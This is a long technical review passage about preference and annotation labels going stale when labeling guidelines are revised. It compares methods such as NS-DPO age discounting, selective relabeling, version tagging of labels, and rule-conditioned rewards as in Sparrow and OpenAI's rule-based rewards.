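The share of contradictory labels partly explains this. If 70% of pairs flip at step 51, old labels that contradict the new standard make up 35% of the training data. If they flip at step 66, the share is 46%. In both cases most labels still favor the right response, so a model that can't tell which pairs flipped may treat the contradictory labels as noise. But for a change at step 81 the share is 56%, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

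Son and colleagues also found no loss when ArmoRM labeled every step, and they recommend NS-DPO even to teams unsure whether preferences have changed. Their test was probably too small to detect a modest loss. In OpenAI's summarization project, each doubling of the data added 1.1 points. At that rate, going from 10,000 comparisons to an effective 3,850 would lose about 1.5 points, while the margin of error on 500 test pairs is about four points.

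### Discarding old data with a sliding window

A sliding window keeps only the comparisons from the last w steps. Son and colleagues tried this only on a small synthetic problem without a language model. Eight numbers described the true preferences, which stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually for the next 33, then stayed fixed again.

Training with a window of 33 steps, which excluded nearly all the conflicting data, reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but took longer. Longer windows included old comparisons and lowered accuracy, while a window of ten steps slowed training further. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, γ, and its accuracy was above 80% for any value between 0.5 and 0.97.

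That is an advantage when nobody knows when preferences changed. After a guideline revision, the team knows the date and can start the window there. For their language-model experiments, Son and colleagues don't report training a model only on labels made after the change, so their results show that discounting old labels can beat pooling them with new ones, but not that it beats discarding them.

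In the Helpful-Harmless experiments, NS-DPO actually came close to discarding them. The researchers calculated γ from the change point, with the formula

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − change point).

For a change at step 81, this gives a γ of about 0.76 and leaves the old labels only 0.4% of the total weight. But it also discounts valid labels, so one made at step 81, just after the change, counts only 0.5% as much as one made at step 100. The 15,000 comparisons are then equivalent to about 1,100, whereas dropping only the labels made before step 81 would keep about 3,000 at full weight.

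### The time step in the prompt, or the guideline's text

A team can tell the model when each label was made instead of reweighting the labels. Son and colleagues tried this on GlobalOpinionQA, an Anthropic dataset of survey answers about global issues from people in different countries. The first 33 steps followed opinion in the United States and the last 33 followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, with a gradual transition between them. The researchers kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries.

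NS-DPO exceeded 60% accuracy, while ordinary DPO reached about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO "does not help meaningfully".

The paper doesn't investigate why, but the design suggests some reasons. A number such as 87 contains no information about what people preferred at step 87, so the model has to learn that from about 100 comparisons per step. It also has to learn how the number interacts with the content of the responses, because both responses in a pair follow the same prompt and the same number. The test uses step 101, which never appears in training.

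Including the guideline's text in the model's input could avoid some of these problems. Earlier training has already partly taught a language model what "choose the shorter one" means, so it does not have to learn the rule from the labels alone. Comparisons made months apart under the same clause would share the same text, and a revised clause might affect the model's judgments before anyone had collected labels under it. Sparrow and rule-based rewards both put a rule into the model's input.

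*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) offers indirect support. In its early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Written descriptions of the preference behind each pair improved labeling by language models and helped the team avoid conflicting pairs. But using descriptions to sort training data is different from giving them to a reward model as input.

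Guideline text can also fail if labelers learn part of the standard through feedback, as they did in OpenAI's summarization project. Son and colleagues did not test a plain version tag, but one might be a useful compromise because it has only a few values, each with thousands of comparisons, and the current value appears in training.

### What the regret bound promises

Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on NS-DPO's regret, which is the difference in expected reward between the best possible model and the trained one, judged by preferences at step T. They separate learning error, which comes from having a finite number of noisy choices, from tracking error, which comes from using choices made when preferences were different. A smaller γ reduces the influence of outdated choices but leaves less data to learn from.

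The proof relies on a variation budget, B_T. Suppose a list of numbers describes the preferences at each step. The distance between one step's list and the next measures how far preferences moved, and B_T is an upper limit on the sum of these distances. One large revision and a hundred small shifts can use the same budget, so the proof doesn't need to assume when preferences changed or how suddenly. It does assume that the team knows B_T, because the discount depends on it:

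γ = 1 − √(B_T / (d · T)),

where d is the length of the list. If the budget is close to zero, γ is close to 1 and NS-DPO is nearly ordinary DPO. In the synthetic problem, preferences move a total distance of about 3.14, with d = 8 and T = 101, so the formula recommends a γ of about 0.94. For real labels, the team would have to estimate the distance. If it double-labels pairs to do so, it will also learn which topics changed, and a single discount cannot use that information.

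With a fixed budget, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Standard methods that assume fixed preferences need four times as much. The proof also covers only models that score responses as a weighted sum of fixed features, which are considerably simpler than language models.

Another assumption is that the number of comparisons per step stays between fixed limits, and the bound gets looser as those limits move apart. They can be far apart in practice, since Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 grew about 45-fold.

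### Age is a poor substitute for the guideline version

Because the simulations assign times at random, early and late steps contain the same mixture of prompts and responses, and only the labeling standard changes. In a real project, giving old labels less weight would also favor responses from newer models, which is one reason some developers prefer recent batches. A gain in accuracy would therefore not show that the old labels followed an outdated standard.

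The simulated changes were also much broader than most revisions are likely to be. Suppose a new clause takes effect at step 81 and reverses the preferred answer on medication doses, which make up 2% of 10,000 comparisons. About 160 old labels would then be wrong. Removing them would leave 9,840 comparisons at full weight. A discount of 0.95 would reduce the whole dataset to an effective size of 3,850 comparisons, and the wrong labels would still carry 35% of the weight among medication pairs.

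Medication questions are easy to recognize, so the model could keep applying the old rule to just those questions. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this, as with any narrow revision, so the small difference between DPO and NS-DPO in the milder simulations is no evidence that the old labels are harmless.

Corrections to individual labels avoid this waste, as when *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flipped 2,890 labels in HH-RLHF and deleted only 974 pairs.

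Discounting labels by age can even give more weight to the wrong ones. If a developer adds the length clause in March and withdraws it in June, the February labels follow the current guideline better than the May labels, but the discount gives the May labels more weight. Tagging labels with their guideline version would let the team group the February labels with those from June.

The effect of γ also depends on how the team divides time. With 14 weekly batches, as for Llama 2, a γ of 0.95 gives a label in the first batch 51% of the weight of a label in the last. If the batches are equal in size, γ would have to be about 0.69 for the first half of them to carry only 7% of the total weight, as in the 100-step example.

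### Later work on drifting preferences

Giving older labels less weight assumes that later choices are better evidence of what the developer wants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. When asked the same question about the same case again, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

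Two groups containing about half of the participants tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. If they were tired, discounting older labels would give more weight to their less careful choices. Keswani and colleagues consider reweighting appropriate when people change their minds, and noise-tolerant training methods appropriate when people are inconsistent, but they found that choices alone rarely show which is happening. A written guideline revision is easier to handle because the developer knows why the labels should change.

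*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with people whose standards drift while they score an agent's behavior in real time. It assumes that each person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds and compares scores only within such windows. Preference labels are already similarly protected when a labeler becomes stricter overall, because the labeler judges both responses at once, but they are not protected when a new criterion changes which response is better.

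Research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes the payoff, offers an alternative to discounting. *DARLING* (2026) contrasts methods that steadily discount or discard older data with methods that test for a change and restart learning when they find one. Restarting suits an abrupt change such as a broad guideline revision, but after a narrow revision it discards too many labels that are still valid.

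*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) adds a change detector to an ordinary learning algorithm and needs no variation budget. It also makes the learner try options on a fixed schedule, which serves a similar purpose to OpenAI's anchor comparisons. A team with version tags already knows when its guidelines changed, but it could use a detector to look for labeler drift.

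NS-DPO fits a model to preferences at one point in time, so the next revision requires more training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from example comparisons in its input. After a revision, a team could replace the examples instead of retraining. The paper's theory shows that adding data on how long people take to choose makes it possible to recover preferences that are new to the model, so teams would have to record these times along with the choices.

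*LifeAlign* (2025) aims to prevent training on new preferences from erasing old ones that still apply. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a general loss that rewards fit to current preferences and penalizes departures from earlier versions of the model. After the medication revision, this penalty would help preserve good answers about cooking and spreadsheets, but it would also hold the model to the outdated rule on medication questions, so the team would need to exempt them. DPO's own penalty for moving away from a reference model has a similar limit. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that such a penalty restricts how far a model can drift but does not correct an outdated reward.

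## Relabeling, discarding and recording versions: moderation data, HH-RLHF and ImageNet

A team can find the old labels that no longer fit and replace or remove only those, instead of giving every old label less weight. OpenAI developed a routine for finding labeling mistakes while building a content moderation classifier, which detects sexual, hateful, violent, harassing or self-harm text. These labels classify single texts instead of recording preferences, and the routine didn't look for labels that a guideline revision had made outdated.

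### Labels that a model disputes

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how they looked for mislabeled texts in their training data. They periodically split the data in two and trained a model on each half. Each model then scored the half it had not seen, and the team flagged every text where the prediction and the label disagreed. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, labelers went through all the flagged texts again.

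The split matters because a model can memorize a wrong label in its own training data. If a tired labeler marks a recipe as violent, the other half of the data probably contains similar recipes with correct labels, so the model trained on that half predicts a different label. The 30% threshold also limits the cost, since at that error rate the team buys about 3.3 new labels for each error it corrects.

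This check can miss labels that consistently follow an old standard, and so can the ten reward models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used to find mislabeled pairs. Suppose labelers once marked every quoted insult as hateful, and a revised guideline exempts quotations in news reports. If most labels on such texts are old, most will be old in each random half too, so both models will learn the old standard and the check will flag the new labels instead. Auditors who know the revised guideline will see that the flagged labels are correct and leave them alone, but nobody will review the old ones.

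The disputed new labels can also keep ordinary mistakes from being corrected. If the team flags 600 quotations with correct new labels and 1,000 other texts, 450 of them mislabeled, only 28% of the flagged texts have wrong labels. That is below the threshold, so the 450 mistakes stay in the data.

Splitting the data by guideline version would work better. If a model were trained only on new labels, its predictions would differ from the old labels on quotations, as long as the new data contained enough quotations. Splitting the data requires a record of which labels are old.

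The 30% threshold doesn't carry over to preference labels. In OpenAI's projects, two labelers chose the same response about 73% of the time, so an auditor would disagree with about 27% of labels even if nobody had made a clear mistake. The disagreement rate would be higher on flagged pairs, which are often close calls. A team would have to compare the auditors' disagreement rate with the usual rate on similar pairs.

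The moderation team's auditors checked each category separately because some categories were rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a labeler who never used that category would still be right about it 99.96% of the time. For each category, the auditors took ten texts that labelers had placed in it and ten that the model rated as more than 50% likely to belong. After a narrow revision to the guidelines, a team can likewise sample from the topic the new clause covers instead of from the whole dataset.

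### HH-RLHF under selected safety rules

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) relabeled comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept the same responses but changed both the instructions and the labelers, replacing people with a language model.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A small language model, the Rule Adapter, then chose five rules for each pair. It had learned from examples to pick the rules with the highest values of

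|s(A) − s(B)| + γ · similarity(rule, prompt),

where s(A) and s(B) measure how well each response follows the rule, and γ sets how much the rule's relevance to the prompt counts. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged both responses by the five chosen rules, and the response with the higher average score became the preferred one.

Li and colleagues trained reward models on the original human labels and on the new ones, then tested them on the safety tasks in RewardBench. The figures are averages of two runs.

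| Comparisons | Labels | All safety tasks | Questions a model should refuse (one of four such sets) | Harmless questions that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Human | 92.4% | 76.1% | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | Rule-based | 93.6% | 85.7% | 91.6% |
| 5,000 | Human | 91.2% | 72.8% | 94.0% |
| 5,000 | Rule-based | 93.7% | 90.1% | 89.6% |

The new labels made the reward models better at favoring refusals of dangerous requests, but worse at favoring answers to harmless ones. The overall score rose partly because refusal is the preferred response in 490 of the 740 test items. The relabeling looks more like a move to a more cautious standard than a correction of mistakes. The training samples came from the whole of HH-RLHF, including the comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful response, so many of the original labels were based on a different criterion from the new ones.

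Li and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, and nobody checked a sample of the new labels by hand. One of their worked examples, from other data, shows why such a check is useful. A user asks the model to talk like Chandler, the sarcastic character in the sitcom *Friends*. Three of the five selected rules are to avoid rudeness, avoid judgmental language and stay polite, so a friendly greeting beats a sarcastic one. The researchers consider this choice sensible, but the sarcastic greeting arguably does what the user asked. Their proof that the selection method is optimal assumes that the rules give independent evidence, but these three measure almost the same thing.

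### Sending likely errors to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes using human annotators only for pairs that a language model has probably mislabeled. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by how far the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's. A large gap means that the label fits a strong pattern in the data, while a small or negative gap suggests an error.

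The method automatically flips the lowest-ranked labels and sends the next-lowest to people. It then trains a new reward model on their answers, each repeated four times, together with the labels it scores as most reliable, and starts another round.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarization comparisons. In the main test, they ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, human answers for 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs, raised the reward model's test accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summarization data, answers for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Collecting the same number of human answers on random pairs produced about a sixteenth of the gain on HH-RLHF and a fifth on the summarization data.

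However, this was a simulation with no new human labeling. The "human" answers were the datasets' existing labels, which the researchers had altered by training a reward model on all of them and flipping those it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summarization data. In HH-RLHF that is about 40,000 labels, four times as many as the method later requested from "people".

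To check the flipped labels, Xu and colleagues trained one assistant on them and another on the originals, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each with a reference model. On HH-RLHF, the assistant trained on flipped labels beat the reference model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the other. On summaries, the figures were 60.2% and 59.4%. The flips seem to have helped on average, but they also removed labels that a reward model predicted poorly, so the 89.6% is probably higher than the same number of real human answers would achieve.

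After a guideline revision, a team could try the method with its old labels in place of GPT-4o's. Its weakness would be that the labels it trusts would include those that consistently follow the old rule. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top before the first round, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 40 pairs from a quarter of HH-RLHF. If a new clause reversed 4% of the labels, one or two of those pairs would have a reversed label.

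Their other experiments show that wrong labels can easily cancel out the effect of corrections. Without any human answers, five rounds on HH-RLHF raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding about 8,000 human answers without repeating them or excluding doubtful labels gave 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%. A team that relabels a small part of its data may therefore need to give the new labels extra weight or remove the old labels that contradict them.

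### ImageNet: a second pass under the final guidelines

Sometimes a guideline revision affects so much of a dataset that searching for outdated labels saves little work. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators to relabel the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers. The guidelines changed midway, although the annotators were labeling images rather than giving preferences.

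At first, annotators marked every object that belonged to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team changed the rule so that annotators marked only objects that a person notices immediately. It also rewrote class definitions and added attributes to settle recurring questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team discovered many of these problems in its group chat, or when several annotators unknowingly labeled the same control images differently.

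A new definition of one class mainly affects images that might contain it, which the team can look up by class, but a change to the rule about which objects to mark affects every image. The team therefore began a second pass in which annotators revisit the images under the final guidelines. They also return to objects they had marked "not sure" the first time. These marks are an easy way to keep a list of labels that a later clarification might settle.

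The second pass changed both the guidelines and the model suggestions shown to annotators. The suggestions came from two image-recognition models in the first pass and from newer multimodal language models in the second. In an earlier study of difficult images, annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer about half the time when it disagreed with them. A count of labels changed in the second pass would therefore combine the effects of the final guidelines and the new suggestions. Showing annotators the old suggestions for a random sample of images in the second pass would separate the two effects.

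Volkov and colleagues also report that about 12% of ImageNet's original labels were wrong. They got that figure by comparing the 2012 labels with the new ones, so it doesn't measure how many labels the midway revision changed.

The second pass was still under way when they published, though they expected only minor refinements. They found several classes in 33.3% of images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier relabeling projects, and they attribute the higher figure to their original rule of marking everything visible, which they had since abandoned. A reader who didn't know about that rule might think the whole difference came from the images.

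### When new labels do better alone

Few studies compare pooling labels from two guideline versions with using only the newer labels. *EvidenceOutcomes* (Zhou, Newbury and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 500 medical abstracts, makes a rough comparison possible. Annotators marked the outcomes that clinical trials had measured. After labeling most of the abstracts under version 1 of the guidelines, the team made three changes, such as specifying when to include the words "from baseline", and revised the labels on all 500 abstracts to match version 2.

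The team also labeled 140 abstracts from an older dataset, EBM-NLP, whose creators had followed different guidelines. The two sets of labels shared 606 outcomes. Another 650 appeared only in the new labels and 695 only in the old ones.

The table shows how well models found the outcomes marked under the new guidelines. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

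| Training data | F1 on the new labels |
|---|---|
| 4,547 EBM-NLP abstracts | 0.42 |
| Both datasets | 0.53 |
| 500 new abstracts | 0.69 |

On the new standard, training on the 500 new abstracts alone worked better than adding the 4,547 old ones. Zhou and colleagues present pooling as an improvement on the old dataset, and it was. Guideline differences are probably not the only reason the old data lowered performance, because crowd workers made the old training labels and may have made more mistakes. The comparison is also between two projects' guidelines, which usually differ more than successive versions of one guideline do.

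Markov and colleagues had a similar experience with public moderation datasets, which defined their categories differently. The public data helped the team build a first model, but could worsen performance once they had enough labels of their own.

### Keeping, relabeling or discarding 100,000 comparisons

For a narrow revision, the best choice depends on how well the developer can find the affected pairs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs labeled under the old guideline and adds this clause: "For tax questions, prefer the response that states which year its figures apply to." The clause affects 4,000 of the pairs. On these, labelers chose the response without the year 80% of the time under the old guideline and choose it 20% of the time under the new one.

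A search for tax questions flags 6,000 pairs, of which 3,600 are affected and 2,400 are not. It misses another 400 affected pairs. Each new label costs $2. The team then collects another 10,000 comparisons under the new guideline, of which 400 concern tax. The last column of the table shows how often a reward model would predict that labelers choose the response without the year, if it cannot distinguish old labels from new ones. The correct figure is 20%.

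| What the team does with the old data | Comparisons available | Cost of relabeling | Predicted choice of the response without the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 110,000 | $0 | 75% |
| Discards the flagged pairs | 104,000 | $0 | 50% |
| Relabels the flagged pairs | 110,000 | $12,000 | 25% |
| Relabels everything | 110,000 | $200,000 | 20% |
| Discards everything | 10,000 | $0 | 20% |

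Discarding the 3,600 flagged pairs works less well than relabeling them. Discarding removes most of the outdated tax labels, but the only old tax pairs left are the 400 that the search missed, which all follow the old rule and exactly balance the 400 new ones. Relabeling turns the flagged pairs into evidence for the new rule, so the missed pairs have much less influence.

Discarding all the old labels lets the reward model learn the right answer on tax but wastes 96,000 valid labels. In OpenAI's summarization project, doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. On that trend, training on 10,000 comparisons instead of 110,000 would lower accuracy by nearly four points. Keeping all the old labels would lower overall accuracy by about 2.4 points, with all of the loss on tax questions. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would prefer to keep the outdated labels, even though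 the reward model would then favor the wrong response on the topic that prompted the revision.

Relabeling the flagged pairs costs $3.33 for each affected pair. A broader search might flag 19,500 pairs and find 3,900 of the affected ones, at $90 for each of the 300 extra affected pairs. Relabeling everything instead of the original 6,000 would cost $470 for each of the 400 affected pairs that were missed. That might be worthwhile for advice that could injure someone, but probably not for tax years.

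The missed pairs are rarely a random sample. A search for the word "tax" finds "Which tax bracket am I in?" but not "Can I write off my van?" If all questions like the second keep their old labels, the reward model can learn the new rule for one phrasing and the old rule for the other, even if the average looks good.

The team can estimate how many pairs the search missed by reading a random sample of the other 94,000 prompts. A sample of 1,000 would contain about four affected prompts, a count consistent with about 100 to 960 missed pairs. This check takes fairly little work because readers only decide whether the clause applies and don't have to compare two responses. Reading the prompts most similar to those already flagged would find more of the missed pairs, but it would not give an unbiased estimate of the total.

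A team that discards a label can still keep the prompt and the two responses. Old prompts are valuable, especially if they came from real users or took labelers time to write. The team can relabel the old pair later, or generate two new responses with its current model for people to compare. New responses make more sense if the old ones are so poor that the current model would hardly ever write them. The old pair is better for measuring the effect of the guideline revision by double labeling.

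Relabeling the flagged pairs also provides second labels, but only for pairs whose labels the team expected to change. To estimate the flip rate for the whole dataset, the team also needs to relabel a random sample and compare the result with the usual disagreement between labelers, as in the HelpSteer2 example.

### What to store with each label

All of these methods are easier if the team knows which guideline each label followed. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organizations about labeling data for self-driving cars. Companies said they kept their guidelines under version control, but some interviewees still had trouble connecting labels to versions. One research head wanted to know "which batch followed which version of the rules" and said the team could not trace problems to an annotation version.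 The team had also lost 15% of its labels for 3D scans because of conflicts between versions.

These are one person's reports about road scenes, not measurements from preference data. Another interviewee described sending finished batches back for correction after the team added a new property, and a third estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labeling properly from the start. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a companion paper by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues that apparently draws on the same interviews, a researcher warned that older datasets become outdated or inconsistent without proper metadata.

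A version tag is the most important field, but it alone cannot show why choices changed. Each additional field helps rule out another explanation.

| Field | What it allows a team to do |
|---|---|
| Guideline version, linked to the full text | Train or test on one version, and find the labels that an edited clause may affect |
| Date and time | Look for a sudden change at a revision, or gradual drift between revisions |
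| Labeler (an anonymous code is enough) | Compare the same people's choices before and after a revision |
| Models that wrote the responses | Compare guideline versions on responses from the same models |
| Interface and rating scale | Check whether choices changed when the form did |
| Original label, revised label, and who or what revised it | Count the changes, check them by hand, and undo a bad revision |

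Suppose labelers choose the shorter response in 40% of pairs under version 3 and 55% under version 4. With these fields, the team can limit the comparison to people who worked under both versions, pairs from the same two models, and labels made with the same form. If the gap is still 15 points, changes in labelers, models or the form are unlikely to explain it. The prompts or the labelers' training may also have changed, so double labeling is the stronger test.

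The tag should name the guideline version that the labeler used. Saeeda and colleagues found that annotation teams often had to adapt to new requirements without updated documents or training. If the system automatically attaches the latest version number, some labels made under the old instructions will carry the new tag. It is safer to show the guideline inside the labeling tool and have the tool record which text it displayed. The team also has to store the full text of each version so that people can look up the instructions behind a tag.

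When someone revises a label, they should keep the original alongside the new one. In Dao, Ly and colleagues' *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms in 317 abstracts on prion diseases, annotators refined the guidelines as they labeled the training data. Two annotators then independently labeled 70 further abstracts for the test set, with an agreement score of 81.78 out of 100. They resolved their disagreements together and updated the training labels to match those decisions.

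This made the dataset more consistent, which is what most users need. But the published test set contains only one merged set of labels, so an outsider cannot use it alone to recalculate the agreement score or see which terms the annotators disagreed about. The final training labels also don't show how many answers changed when Dao and colleagues applied the decisions retroactively. Releasing the earlier labels as a separate file would have preserved this information without complicating the main dataset.

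EvidenceOutcomes has a similar gap, even though its team numbered the guideline versions. Each line in its annotation files contains an identifier, the label type, the start and end positions, and the marked text, but not the annotator, date or guideline version. The team revised every abstract to version 2, so users can tell which rules apply now without a tag, but they would need the version 1 labels to measure the effect of the three changes.

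Public preference datasets vary in what they record. Xu and colleagues describe an HH-RLHF example as a conversation, a preferred response and a rejected one. These are enough to train a reward model, but not to compare labelers, dates or guideline versions. PRISM also links each rating to a person and to the model that produced the response. OpenAI's summarization data includes a "batch" field and labeler codes, but nothing that identifies the instructions labelers were given.

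Relabeled datasets need even more detail. If someone published the HH-RLHF labels that Li and colleagues produced, users would need to know the original human choice, the model that made the new label, and the five rules it applied. If a developer later withdrew the politeness rule, the team could then find every pair where that rule had counted and recalculate the result from the other four scores.

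## Sparrow and rule-based rewards: keeping the rule separate from the label

A version tag helps a team find outdated labels, but an ordinary reward model doesn't take the tag as input, so labels made under different rules still appear to conflict. DeepMind's dialogue assistant Sparrow (2022) and OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) avoid this problem for part of their data. Sparrow's reward model takes the rule as input along with the dialogue. In OpenAI's method, a language model judges each response against the current rules during training, so no stored verdicts can go out of date. Neither project documents how revising a guideline affected existing labels. Sparrow's team focused on different rules over time, and OpenAI's main results compare training methods under a single policy.

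### One rule, one question

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow with 23 short rules. One of them forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. A labeler saw one rule, tried to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then rated whether it had. The team collected 14,576 such dialogues and had each rated against one or more rules, which gave about 27,500 ratings.

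The rule reward model is a language model that reads the dialogue, followed by the question of whether Sparrow followed the rule. The question includes the rule's full text, and the model learns to answer "Yes" or "No" as the labelers did.

Suppose Sparrow explains how index funds work, and a labeler marks the financial rule as followed because the question was general. The developer then deletes the exception for general questions, and another labeler marks the same dialogue as a violation. These labels would contradict each other if the input left out the rule, but Sparrow's format includes it, so the labels belong to different inputs and one model can learn both. The revision also leaves the other 22 rules unchanged, and only 1,013 ratings, less than 4% of the total, concern financial advice.

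The rule's text also has meaning for a language model before this training starts, unlike the time steps, which Son and colleagues added to prompts with little effect.

The project did change during collection, as the team targeted the more harmful rules later and the dialogues came from many successive models. Labelers found violations in 41% of ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, but in 8% for the rule against legal advice. Part of that gap may come from differences in the models' responses, if the two sets of ratings cover different models. After some labelers felt bad about what they had typed, the team also edited the instructions for provoking violations to say that a conversation need not reflect the labeler's own beliefs. This may have changed how hard labelers tried to provoke violations, but it didn't change what counted as one. The paper doesn't mention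 rewording a rule or returning to earlier ratings, so it doesn't directly test the format's main advantage.

### A test with few examples but no new rules

Glaese and colleagues tested whether the rule's text helps when data is scarce. They used 538 dialogues in which labelers had tried to provoke violations of particular harm rules, and had other labelers rate each dialogue against all the rules. They trained two classifiers on 70% of the dialogues and tested them on the rest. One classifier received the rules along with the dialogue, while the other received only the dialogue and learned a single label, safe or unsafe. Both predicted whether the dialogue broke any rule.

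The researchers scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random rule-breaking dialogue a higher risk score than a random compliant one. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Classifier that reads the rules | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 377 dialogues) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half (about 188 dialogues) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that was given the rules did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. The rule text may not explain the whole improvement, since this classifier was also trained on a separate label for each rule and with a different method. The test set was also small, at about 160 dialogues.

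More importantly for guideline revisions, the experiment included every rule in training. It therefore supports using rule text when labels are few, but doesn't show that the model can apply a rule it has never seen. A team could test this by training on 22 rules and evaluating on the ratings for the remaining one. Rewording a familiar rule so that some verdicts flip would be a harder test, because the model could keep applying the old wording.

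Specific rules also made labelers more consistent. Their agreement on whether a dialogue broke any of the specific rules was 0.53 by Krippendorff's α, compared with 0.37 when they judged the same dialogues by one general rule against harmful statements. A specific rule leaves less for each labeler to interpret, so it probably also limits labeler drift.

### The comparisons without a rule

The team also used ordinary preference labels to make Sparrow helpful. Labelers chose the best of two to five responses, without a rule to apply. The reward model used about 73,000 of these comparisons, a third of them from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system for answering questions with quoted evidence. If the team had changed its idea of a good response, these comparisons would have had the same problem as any other labels pooled across guideline versions. Even without such a change, they may have conflicted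 with the rules, because many of these labelers had never done the rule tasks and could have chosen rule-breaking responses without knowing it.

In reinforcement learning, the team combined the two kinds of judgment:

reward = preference score + average rule score − length penalty

The formula also included a further deduction for badly formatted output. A developer can change the formula without collecting new labels, for example by counting the medical-advice rule twice. Glaese and colleagues consider this ability to reweight rules afterwards a key practical advantage. In InstructGPT's data, by contrast, the priorities were part of each label.

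The length penalty deducts a small amount for every token. In the screw example, a developer who found the responses too long could have raised such a penalty instead of adding a clause to the guideline. The old comparisons would still favor long answers, but a large enough penalty would outweigh that preference.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's method goes further and uses no human preference labels for safety. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains that human safety data "can become outdated as safety guidelines evolve" with more capable models or new user behavior. It also describes a labeling problem that arose without a change in guidelines. In one experiment, some labelers ranking responses about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The instructions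 didn't cover this, so labelers decided for themselves. Fixing such data often means relabeling it or collecting more.

Mu and colleagues divide the policy into propositions, which are yes/no statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it refuses, and that it uses judgmental language. A language model, called the grader, reads the response and one proposition at a time, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. Separate rules specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request. The total reward is

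R_total = R_RM + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_RM is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons that concern only helpfulness and contain no unsafe requests. Each φ is a number based on the grader's answers, and each w is a weight.

Suppose a user asks for a note that will frighten a neighbor into moving out. Response A is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Response B is "I can't help with that." The developer at first wants refusals to include an apology, then decides that apologies sound insincere. With made-up numbers and a weight of 2 for refusing, the rewards would be:

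| | Helpfulness score | Probability of "apologizes" | Probability of "refuses" | Total, apology weight +0.5 | Total, apology weight −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.67 | 1.69 |
| Response B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 2.29 | 2.27 |

The preferred response changes from A to B, although the grader's answers stay the same. Whether a response apologizes is a fact about its text, so the answer remains true when the developer stops wanting apologies. If a labeler had compared the two responses and chosen A, that label would have combined this fact with the old policy, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

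Developers can fit the weights to rankings instead of setting them by hand. Mu and colleagues had a model write several responses to each prompt, such as a perfect refusal, two refusals with chosen faults and a response containing the forbidden content. The policy determines how these should rank, so the team could fit the weights without asking labelers for comparisons.

The researchers labeled only 518 responses by hand, proposition by proposition, and used them to tune the grader's prompts. Sparrow's rule data came from more than 14,000 dialogues.

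OpenAI scored the finished assistants by F1, which here penalizes both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. The assistant trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues attribute the advantage over human feedback mainly to fewer needless refusals. A perfectly safe assistant would score 91.7 if it handled only about 85% of harmless requests properly. The gain over the helpful-only baseline is just 1.3 points. The scores show that the rules can work as a reward, but because all three apply to one fixed policy, they don't measure how well an assistant adapts after a revision.

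### What has to be redone when a rule changes

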